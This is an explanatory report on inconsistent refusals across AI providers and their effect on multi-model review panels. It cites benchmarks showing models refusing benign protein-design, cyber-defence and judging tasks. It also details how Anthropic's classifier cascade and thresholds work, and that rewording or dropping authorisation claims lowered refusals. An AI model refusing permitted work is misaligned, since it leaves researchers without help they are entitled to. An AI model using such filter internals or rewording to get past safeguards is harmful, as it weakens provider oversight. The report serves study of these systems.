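# Inconsistent refusals across AI providers and their effect on multi-model review panels

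## What a multi-model review panel is and where refusals come from

A multi-model review panel is a group of AI models, usually from different companies, that judge the same material separately before someone combines their verdicts. The material can be a scientific paper, a piece of code, a system log or an answer that another model wrote. Each model acts as one referee and returns a score, a label or an accept-or-reject decision as its verdict. The companies restrict what their models will handle, mostly in areas such as biological weapons and hacking, and each company sets its own limits. A panel that works well on ordinary material can therefore lose a referee on sensitive material when one of its models refuses to review it.

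Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) used such a panel in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* to measure how well ten commercial models diagnose real inpatients, using patient records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists worked out reference diagnoses for 300 cases, but scoring ten models on four criteria per case required more than 10,000 evaluations, far more than the specialists could supply. A jury of three models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did the scoring instead. Each juror received the diagnosis under test and the specialists' reference, but not the patient's record or the name of the model that had produced the diagnosis. It scored diagnostic accuracy, the list of alternative diagnoses, clinical reasoning and patient safety from 1 to 5. The result was the mean of the three jurors' scores.

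The jurors ranked the ten models in nearly the same order (the lowest correlation between two jurors' rankings was 0.89), but they differed in strictness. o3 was the most lenient and Opus 4.1 the strictest, and the jury as a whole marked about one point below the specialists, so Bassett and colleagues used 330 human scores to fit a separate correction for each juror. On diagnostic accuracy, the jury's marks correlated with the specialists' at 0.68, compared with 0.40 for a second group of doctors, who re-marked only 30 of the diagnoses. The two were nearly equal on another measure of agreement, weighted kappa (0.44 and 0.41). Bassett and colleagues mention no refusal by any juror. If Opus 4.1 had declined some of the cases, the uncorrected mean of the other two jurors would have tended to be higher on those cases, even if the diagnoses were no better.

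### Why panels mix providers

The usual justification for multi-model panels comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). Researchers then routinely had one large model, most often OpenAI's GPT-4, mark the answers of other models. This was expensive, and models tend to favour their own output. Another group had tried using several judges in 2023, but only with large models that compared answers in pairs. Verga and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Cohere, used three smaller models from three companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model scored the answers separately. The researchers then combined the scores by vote for right-or-wrong answers and by average for five-point scales.

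The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 and agreed more closely with human markers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, its kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. Much of this gain seems to have come from dropping a poorly prompted GPT-4 rather than from pooling. Haiku alone reached 0.749 on the same questions and slightly beat the panel on another set, and GPT-4 rose to 0.725 when the prompt told it not to overthink.

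The evidence of self-preference is a better reason to mix companies. On one set of harder questions, each model that also served as a judge marked itself more generously, relative to human markers, than any other judge did. When GPT-4 ranked chatbots, it placed another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters had placed that version fourth. The panel's errors also varied less across the assessed models than any single judge's did. However, Bassett and colleagues looked for self-preference in their jury and found none.

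People also hope that the mistakes of models from different companies will cancel out, though in practice these models share many errors. Some medical results are still encouraging. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models checked whether clinical summaries contained the required facts, and it agreed with the majority vote of seven physicians far more closely than any single model did. Its kappa was 81%, against 67% for a single physician. A cheaper jury of three models also passed the study's test of being no worse than one human expert.

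By 2026, mixed panels had become something of a norm in research on refusals. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) describe the components that credible studies now share: judges from several vendors, a voting rule such as three out of five, and a published statistic of how well the judges agree. But none of the thirteen collections of malicious-code requests they reviewed came with the kind of agreement statistic they recommend. Judges in this field also evaluate requests for malware and the answers to them, the kind of text that providers build filters to catch.

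### One request through a hosted service

Suppose someone sends a virology manuscript to a hosted model and asks for a score. The request travels along an access path, which includes the interface, the host, the filters, the settings and the model's weights (its learned parameters). Anthropic publishes enough about its own access path for readers to trace the request.

Before the model writes anything, classifiers check the input. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company runs these checks on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results, stored memory and material from connected services. A manuscript attached to a review request can therefore set off the check even when the instruction is harmless, such as scoring the methods section from 1 to 10. Any block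 at this point comes from a provider filter, a safety classifier that the provider runs separately from the model, and the user gets no review from the model they chose.

A provider can respond to a flagged request without blocking it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that when a classifier detects a possible attempt to generate spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's message. Whether the user gets an answer or a refusal then depends on both the provider's instructions and the model. Either way, the reply is in the model's own words, so the user would probably assume that the provider had not intervened.

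The model itself can also refuse because of its training, without a filter being involved. A model refusal arrives as ordinary prose, so a program that expects a number receives a paragraph instead. When people run an open-weight model (one whose parameters people can download) on their own machines without a provider's filter, this is the only kind of refusal to expect.

If the model does start to answer, a filter scores the answer as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's newest paper on its filters, describes a classifier that checks the text in batches, each time together with the request. A single flag stops the rest of the answer, so the user may be left with half a referee's report and no score. A long written report also gives the filter more chances to intervene than a bare number does.

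What happens after a request is flagged depends on the subject and the interface. Anthropic's apps handle many flagged requests by fallback, which by default passes the request to another, usually weaker, model. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The fallback model has its own safety systems and may block the request again. Requests for offensive hacking work go from Opus 5 or 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. Virology and toxicology requests that could serve harmful ends go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. Opus 5 has no fallback for biology and keeps safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8, so an operator who upgrades a referee from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 subjects the virology manuscript to a stricter filter.

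Programs that call the model directly get automatic fallback only if the customer has set it up. Even with fallback, it can be unclear which model gave a verdict. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers of Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, could not readily tell which model had answered them.

Even when the subject isn't dangerous, Anthropic refuses prompts that try to extract the model's internal reasoning, for example by asking it to write its full chain of thought to an external output. There is no fallback for these refusals. A panel prompt that demands the referee's complete reasoning could trigger one. A request to explain a score should not, since Anthropic lists requests for explanation as allowed.

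Anthropic runs a further check after Claude completes an answer. Claude assesses the conversation and flags possible harm for later review, without showing this to the user. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that this check does not block anything, so it cannot explain a missing verdict.

### How a provider filter reaches yes or no

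A filter's classifier gives each text a risk score, and the filter blocks texts that score above the provider's threshold. With a lower threshold, the filter catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. To catch more harmful requests while blocking fewer harmless ones, the provider needs a better classifier. The harmless requests that the filter blocks are false positives, in the sense that the provider's own policy allows them.

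Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples, which it generates from a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. Help with college chemistry homework is on the permitted side, and the synthesis of certain listed chemicals is on the other. Cunningham and colleagues arrange the classifiers in two stages. A very cheap check, a linear probe, runs on every exchange. It takes the activations, the intermediate numbers that the guarded model computes anyway as it writes, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. The system smooths this score over neighbouring words, so that one alarming term does not condemn a harmless passage. When the score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two raw scores:

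final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Only this final score can lead to a refusal, so many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this stage to a clerk who passes doubtful cases up to a manager.

Developers set the thresholds by deciding how much refusal to tolerate. In most of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that a classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and then measured how much harm it caught. For the first stage of an earlier two-stage version, they instead set the threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal safety tests, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

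Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where the filter scored requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so only about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal. Anthropic presents the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which includes any harmful requests the filter rightly stopped. Because nearly all everyday traffic is presumably harmless, the figure is still a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate for everyday use.

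Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals from the previous generation, but the size of the drop depends on the baseline. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the older filters added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues also report 0.073% for their own version of the older design on production traffic, and from that baseline the drop is about a third.

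A panel operator can't use any of these rates to predict what to expect, because everyday traffic rarely involves weapons or viruses, while a panel on virology manuscripts sends nothing else. Cunningham and colleagues observed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Providers also treat the same material differently partly because their first-stage checks are designed differently. OpenAI's, as they describe it, checks whether the content relates to biology at all, so every virology manuscript should go on to OpenAI's second check. Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm and may let the same manuscript through at once.

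A provider may also deliberately accept more false positives. Anthropic states in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it tuned Fable 5's safeguards "conservatively" to release the model quickly. It says the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many queries and these safeguards cover more subjects.

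Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after Fable 5 was announced in June 2026, Anthropic's filter responded to the question "What is protein?" by switching the conversation to a weaker model. By the time the article was published, Fable 5 answered the same question normally. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic had moved the threshold, retrained the classifier or changed something else. Anthropic says in its help pages that it is working to reduce false positives on Fable 5.

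### Disagreement, refusal and failed calls

If o3 scores a diagnosis 4 and Opus 4.1 scores it 3, the jurors disagree, but both scores are evidence of the diagnosis's quality and of how strict each juror is. The panel's voting rule is meant to combine these scores.

A referee that declines has returned no verdict. The model or the filter has treated the material as too risky to handle, which is separate from whether the paper is sound or the code is correct. An operator who records the refusal as a zero or a vote to reject is treating a safety decision as a judgement of quality.

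Calls also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Bassett and colleagues had such failures with the ten models they tested but report none with the jurors. When a call timed out or returned nothing, they allowed up to five attempts, then counted the diagnosis as missing without substituting a value. Retries could not help when a case exceeded a technical limit. Anthropic accepted at most 100 images per call, and its two models returned diagnoses for only about 65% of cases, while Google's returned more than 99%. The missing cases were the ones with the most scans, not a random sample. Bassett and colleagues therefore compared all ten models again on the 195 cases that every model had answered, and the scores barely changed.

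These events can look alike in a log. When Anthropic's filter blocks a direct call and the customer has not set up a fallback, the service returns status code 200, the standard web code for success. The block appears only in the stop reason, a separate field that records why the output ended. A program that checks only for errors will record that refusal as a completed review.

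## Comparing providers on the same material

How often a panel loses a referee to a refusal depends heavily on which models it includes. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put the same 141 protein design requests to 19 models and found that one refused almost all of them while another refused almost none. Protein design is difficult for safety filters because the methods for designing a medicine overlap with those for altering a toxin.

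### Refusal rates on protein-design requests

The requests come in 47 sets of three, and within each set only the target protein changes. The benign version concerns a human protein from a public database of drug targets. The borderline version concerns an organism that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The dual-use version concerns a known toxin, or an organism that requires level 4 or appears on the US government's list of dangerous "select agents". In one set, the requests are for proteins that bind tightly to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein, and a toxin from staphylococcus bacteria. A protein that binds a toxin could become an antidote, so even the dual-use requests describe plausible medical research.

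Weidener and colleagues sent every request to every model five times in May 2026, at temperature 0.7, a setting that lets answers vary from run to run. A jury of three models from NVIDIA, Cohere and AI21 sorted nearly all of the roughly 13,400 answers into five classes: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (deflecting or answering a narrower question), direct refusal, and non-responsive (truncated or off-topic). The jury's majority decided the class, and if all three jurors differed, which happened with only 2% of answers, the strictest class counted. A separate jury of two classified the answers of an NVIDIA model that joined the test late.

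The table gives strict refusal rates, which combine direct and indirect refusals, for nine of the 19 models. The last column shows how well each model separates benign from dual-use requests.

| Model | Company | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All requests | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
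| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 74.6% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 0.379 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

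The benign column matters most to someone who reviews ordinary research. Opus 4.7 answered at most 23.4% of the benign requests, so a panel of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could not have returned all three answers more often than that.

*RefusalBench* gives slightly inconsistent figures for the range of refusal rates, with 0.6% to 94.9% in the text and 0.1% to 94.6% in the table of models. It also defines refusals inconsistently. The methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive answers, while the results count direct and indirect refusals. These discrepancies make little difference for most of the models.

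Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, is the share of dual-use requests that a model refuses minus the share of benign requests that it refuses. Grok 4.20 has the best score of the 19 models, at 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787. A model would score 0 if it refused everything, as Kimi K2.6 nearly does, or if it answered everything, as Llama 3.3 nearly does.

Weidener and colleagues use J to argue that a high refusal rate is not a sign of good safety judgement, and the figures support this. But in calculating J, they count every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, although those requests describe legitimate work. They therefore also calculate a second version, which replaces the dual-use requests with 15 openly harmful ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.132 to 0.922 on this version, because it refused 96% of the openly harmful requests. Someone who needs reviews of legitimate papers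 on dangerous pathogens would probably be better served by Gemini 3.1 Pro than by Grok 4.20, despite Grok's higher J in the table. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 would answer too, but each refused openly harmful requests only once in 75 attempts.

All five researchers work at Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, so they have a commercial interest in models that refuse less. They have published the code, the answers with their classifications, and all the requests except the 15 harmful ones, so others can check the work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since May 2026, and Anthropic changed its biology filters with its new models, so the refusal rates, including the 76.6%, are already too dated to plan a panel around.

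Large gaps in refusal rates between providers predate these models. Weidener and colleagues cite a 2025 test by David Noever and Forrest McKee in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions about controlled substances and a Mistral model attempted all of them. They also cite a test of protein-design tools in which three of six leading models refused every task.

### Different providers refuse different requests

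Two models with similar refusal rates can still refuse different requests. Weidener and colleagues calculated how closely the models' refusals matched, request by request. DeepSeek R1's refusals correlated negatively with those of all four Anthropic models, at between −0.23 and −0.33. R1 tended to fail on requests that Anthropic's models answered, mostly requests to write analysis scripts.

R1's strict refusal rate was 0.3%, or about two of 705 answers, which is too few to produce such a correlation. The correlation must come mostly from answers that the jury classed as non-responsive, which could be technical failures. Weidener and colleagues interpret it as two opposed "refusal logics", but it is weak evidence about DeepSeek's safety policy. A panel would lose the verdict whether R1 refused or failed for technical reasons.

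GPT-5.5 provides a firmer contrast. It refused 97% of the requests to write bioinformatics scripts, which Weidener and colleagues had included as a control because they expected almost no refusals. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused only 47–48% of the same requests. GPT-5.5 refused fewer requests to predict a protein's structure, at 57%. The three Anthropic models refused most often on design work, at rates between 70% and 100% depending on the task. If the models behaved similarly as referees, a panel that used both companies' models would tend to lose OpenAI's reviews on papers with a lot of code and Anthropic's on papers that propose new enzymes.

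If all the referee models refused the same papers, the panel would have no verdicts on those papers and a full set on the rest. When they refuse different papers, more papers get at least one verdict, but fewer get a full set, and the models that contribute to the result vary from paper to paper.

A refusal rate also doesn't show how many answers were only partial. On the dual-use requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro complied fully 16.2% of the time and partially 64.3% of the time, usually adding caveats and omitting something substantive. Nine of the 18 models that Weidener and colleagues class as frontier refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests but partially answered at least a tenth. A model that reviewed manuscripts this way might skip the sensitive part and still return a score, which a program that collects scores would record as an ordinary verdict.

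### Models that refuse to judge

*RefusalBench* asked the models to plan laboratory and computing work, whereas a referee only has to assess text that already exists. Two other studies from 2026 give reason to doubt that filters are less strict about assessment.

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ChatGPT and Gemini to 100 sensitive statements about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and topics such as violence and crime. They wanted models, including one from each company being tested, to judge which answers showed more moderation, meaning content that the service had withheld or softened. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every attempt to have it judge moderation, citing safety reasons. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the task, and the study went ahead without a Google judge.

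Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the two models under test, and in that role it answered the same statements through the programming interface. Its answers averaged more than 2,300 characters, though many were evasive. The judging requests may have failed because the prompt contained both the sensitive statement and two replies to it, which gave it more text that could trigger a filter. An operator who tests a candidate referee only by asking it questions about the subject could miss this problem.

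In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often judge models refused. They built a set of safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages, with English versions, and needed a model to assess other models' responses. They tried three candidates and retried each blocked judgement up to three times. The table shows the share of judgements that still failed or were blocked.

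| Judge | Safe, English | Safe, African languages | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Azime and colleagues stopped the Fable 5 run early to save money, so its figures come from fewer judgements (576 in the last column, compared with more than 900 for the others), but the gap between the judges is far too large for the smaller sample to explain. The unsafe requests include some, such as one for a phishing email that impersonates a refugee agency, that a filter ought to stop when a user wants the email written. But the judges only had to say whether another model had handled the request properly. Fable 5 also failed on about one in ten safe requests in African languages, where a refusal is hard to defend.

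Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol as their only judge, which solved the problem of missing verdicts. Human reviewers in three languages agreed with at least 87% of its labels. However, an OpenAI model was then marking a group that included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which came first by a wide margin. There is no evidence here of the self-preference that Verga and colleagues found, and the judge gave low marks to another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 20B. A judge from another company would still have been safer, but the two that Azime and colleagues tried kept refusing.

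The two studies do not support a fixed ranking of providers. One Anthropic model judged everything Lipphardt and colleagues gave it, but another failed on most of the unsafe material in *AFRIGUARD*. Google's models blocked every request in the first study but only about 5% of the unsafe English requests in the second, which used a newer Google model and different material. OpenAI's models were reliable judges in both studies, yet GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the benign protein-design requests.

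### How much the access path explains

Weidener and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how much a model's provider affects refusals when task and risk level are held constant. They found an odds ratio of 21.03 for Anthropic's models compared with all the others. The odds of refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of other answers, so this does not mean that Anthropic's models refused 21 times as often. On benign requests, Anthropic's models refused 43.8% of the time and the others 12.9%, an odds ratio of about 5. The gap was widest on borderline requests, at 93.1% against 16.5%, and Anthropic's models refused every dual-use request.

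The estimate is less precise than the regression's 12,684 answers suggest. Accounting only for the repeated use of the same requests gives a 95% confidence interval of 14.58 to 30.34. But the answers come from just 18 models, four of them Anthropic's, and a model's answers resemble one another. When Weidener and colleagues grouped the answers by model, they got a wider interval of 5.70 to 77.55, which they recommend. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the four Anthropic models probably share much of their filtering and so are not fully independent.

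Outside Anthropic, it is hard to predict a model's refusal rate from its provider. OpenAI's two models refused 65.8% and 20.7% of all requests, and the other providers' models range from almost no refusals to Kimi's 94.6%. An operator therefore needs refusal rates for the specific model.

The odds ratio covers Anthropic's whole access path, and much of the effect appears to come from the provider filter. All of Anthropic's refusals on the 15 openly harmful requests were filter notices rather than text from the model, as were the vast majority in a follow-up test with different system prompts. Weidener and colleagues add that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals in the main test carry the same reason, "safety policy", which they take as a sign of standard templates. However, their procedure automatically assigned that reason to every filtered response, which weakens this evidence.

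Separating the filter's effect from the model's would require sending the same requests to the same weights along different paths. Lipphardt and colleagues come closer to this by putting their 100 statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the programming interface (API) and the public chat website. They conclude that the websites moderate more. The table shows, for each judge, how many of the 100 statements had an answer from one interface that seemed more moderated than the other's.

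| Judge | Gemini: API stricter | Gemini: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

All three rows show a difference in the same direction, but the human annotators found a net difference of only two statements for each service. Claude Haiku 4.5 found a much larger difference for ChatGPT, but its judgements of that difference matched the humans' on only 14% of statements. A fourth method, a small classifier that rated each answer separately, reversed the result for Gemini, marking 89% of the API answers as moderated and 78% of the website's.

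Lipphardt and colleagues also collected only one answer per statement and interface, so ordinary variation between runs could account for a difference of two. The interfaces apparently differ in more than filtering, since ChatGPT's website gave answers about twice as long as its API did, while Gemini's API gave longer answers than its website. The study is a good reason to test referees through the interface the panel will use, but it is not strong evidence that chat websites are stricter in general.

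### Alarming words and risky tasks

A filter may also react to vocabulary that harmful and harmless requests share. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes how Scale Labs, the research group of the company Scale, analysed 2,390 requests from a student cyber-defence competition. The students were defending live systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 12.2% of them. The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request if it contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass".

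The refusal rate also varied widely by task. It was 43.8% for system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis, which involves little attack vocabulary. A panel could therefore have all its referees when reviewing system logs but lose some when reviewing malware reports.

Campbell attributes the pattern to vocabulary, but the figures do not separate the effect of the words from the effect of the task. Someone who asks about malware will nearly always use malware terms, and may also be asking for something more dangerous than a summary of a log. The post does not name the models, so it cannot show whether providers differ in how strongly they react to such words.

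When the researchers rewrote refused requests to remove claims of authorisation, such as a statement that the user was on the defending team, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell suggests that the models treated the claim as confirmation that the task was dangerous. Similarly, Weidener and colleagues found that a system prompt describing the user as a credentialed researcher raised Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign requests. An operator who adds a sentence about legitimate peer review to the panel's prompt should therefore test whether it reduces refusals.

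*RefusalBench* gives some evidence that a simple list of forbidden words does not explain Anthropic's refusals. For a harmless human protein, the four Anthropic models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the eight types of task in advance by how directly the output could be used, and Anthropic's refusals followed that ranking closely, with a rank correlation of 0.976 (a more conservative measure gives 0.714, with a wide margin of error). For borderline pathogens, Anthropic's models refused 35% of requests to write scripts and all other requests. A filter that reacted only to the names of organisms would have refused these tasks at similar rates.

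Wording could still explain part of this. The one dual-use request that Weidener and colleagues print explicitly calls its target a toxin and a "select agent", and a filter could react to those labels without assessing the task. The researchers did not test paraphrases and acknowledge that they cannot rule out a keyword explanation. The *AFRIGUARD* figures also suggest that wording has some influence. Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked 5% of its judgements on unsafe requests in English, but 36% when the requests were in African languages and meant to have the same meaning. Perhaps the filter blocks more in languages that were less common in its training data because it is less certain about them, although Azime and colleagues do not test this.

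### Country of origin and political material

Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American and Asian models in how often they refused benign requests, where the danger of the material cannot explain a difference (p = 0.393). The median refusal rates were 4.3% for American models and 1.5% for Asian ones. Two Chinese models differed widely even though their makers face the same laws. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of all 19 models, and DeepSeek V3.2 had one of the lowest. But the comparison involved only 11 American and six Asian models, with huge differences within each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Mistral's was the only European model.

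On politically sensitive Chinese-language material, however, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu found substantially higher refusal rates among Chinese models than among models from elsewhere, as Weidener and colleagues report in citing *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Country of origin could matter for politics but not for enzyme design, because a government may care a great deal about what a model writes about its leaders and have no particular rule about enzyme design.

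Refusals can also depend on which country a text is about. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked them for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that allowed free expression and 34% of requests about countries that restricted it. The Board sent the requests from Australia to servers mostly in the United States, so the laws in the user's location do not explain the difference. When the Board asked for opinions instead of flyers and poems, it found no significant difference in refusals.

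The Board does not claim to know the cause, which could be the training data, deliberate restrictions or both. It also warns against relying on the models' own explanations. Some refusals cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. If a panel compares political texts from several countries, it may have fewer referees for texts from the more repressive countries, and the refusal messages won't reliably explain why.

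### The case for stricter filters on stronger models

Providers have a serious argument for treating their strongest models differently. A filter is worth its drawbacks only if the model behind it could give an attacker real help, and stronger models can give more. Weidener and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. They also cite a 2023 exercise in which chatbots took less than an hour to suggest possible pandemic pathogens to students without scientific training. Anthropic's fallback to weaker models follows the same reasoning.

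The *RefusalBench* figures fit this argument within companies. GPT-5.5 refused three times as many requests as GPT-5.4 Mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.8% while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused 1.1%. The argument explains differences between companies much less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro was Google's leading model in the test, yet it answered the great majority of requests that Anthropic's models and GPT-5.5 refused. Google may have judged the danger differently, or relied on the model to leave out the most sensitive details, which would fit its many partial answers.

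Weidener and colleagues call Opus 4.7 a step backwards from Opus 4.6 because nearly all its additional refusals fell on benign requests. A provider could reply that Youden's J gives equal weight to both kinds of error, although helping with one biological weapon would be far worse than turning away many researchers. On that view, a large number of false positives is acceptable, and whether Anthropic's filter produces too many depends on how much it reduces the chance of serious harm. *RefusalBench* did not measure that reduction. It did not test whether determined attackers could get around the filters or whether other models' answers would have been of real use to them.

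Panel operators usually want each company's strongest model as a referee, but on sensitive material that model is often the most likely to refuse.

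## Repeating a request to the same provider

A model that refuses a third of the requests on a subject may refuse the same third every time, and resending a refused manuscript then won't help. If it instead refuses each request on one run in three, a second attempt will usually succeed. A flip is a change in the same model or service's decision on the same request. Flips can come from randomness in how the model generates text, small numerical differences on the provider's servers, or an update. Changes in wording, language or location can also alter a decision, even when the material under review stays the same.

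### Random sampling

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and picking one. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less probable word. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, so in principle the same request should produce the same text. At higher temperatures the choice also depends on a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices.

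Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often these choices change a refusal. He sent 876 harmful requests from two public test sets to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled all 70,080 answers as refusals, partial answers or full answers. For each request, Larsen calculated a Safety Stability Index:

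SSI = number of answers with the most common label / total number of answers

A request that a model refuses 20 times out of 20 scores 1, while one that gets 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers scores 0.5. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8. The table shows the share of requests that received more than one label, both at two of the temperatures and across all 20 runs. It also shows the share that were unstable.

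| Model | Flips at temperature 0 | Flips at temperature 1.0 | Flips across all 20 runs | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 11.8% |

Some of these flips were only between a refusal and a partial answer. The average flip rate across all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen merged partial answers with refusals, and to 17.8% when he merged them with full answers. The 17.8% is closer to the rate a panel would have, because a partial review can still contain a score.

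The models switched between answering and refusing most often on subjects where the limits are unclear. Requests for copyrighted text had a mean stability index of 0.568, while requests about self-harm had 0.990. Requests with blunt words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable than others, presumably because they were easier to classify.

Some of the flips were labelling errors. To estimate how many, Larsen looked at requests whose five answers at temperature 0 were identical character for character, so any difference in their labels had to come from Haiku. Haiku gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and to 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 were therefore labelling errors.

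These percentages probably don't apply to a panel of leading commercial models. Larsen tested small models without a provider filter, and he asked them to carry out harmful requests, whereas a referee assesses existing text.

Larger models often write out a chain of thought before they answer, which adds another source of randomness. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sampled several chains of thought for each request and several answers from each chain. In all four models tested, answers from the same chain varied much less in whether they refused than answers across all the chains for a request. Whether a referee refuses can therefore depend on which chain of thought it happens to generate.

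### Why temperature 0 is not enough

The models Larsen tested did not always give the same answer to a repeated request at temperature 0. Llama gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. In 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab published an explanation for this kind of variation, which the software developer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits of the result. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of addition. If two possible next words are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer continues from that word. Batch size depends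 on how busy the server is, which customers cannot control. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that this is why the answers of nearly all hosted models vary even at temperature 0.

People who run an open-weight model themselves can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software whose results do not depend on the batch size. The software slowed the model by about 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version.

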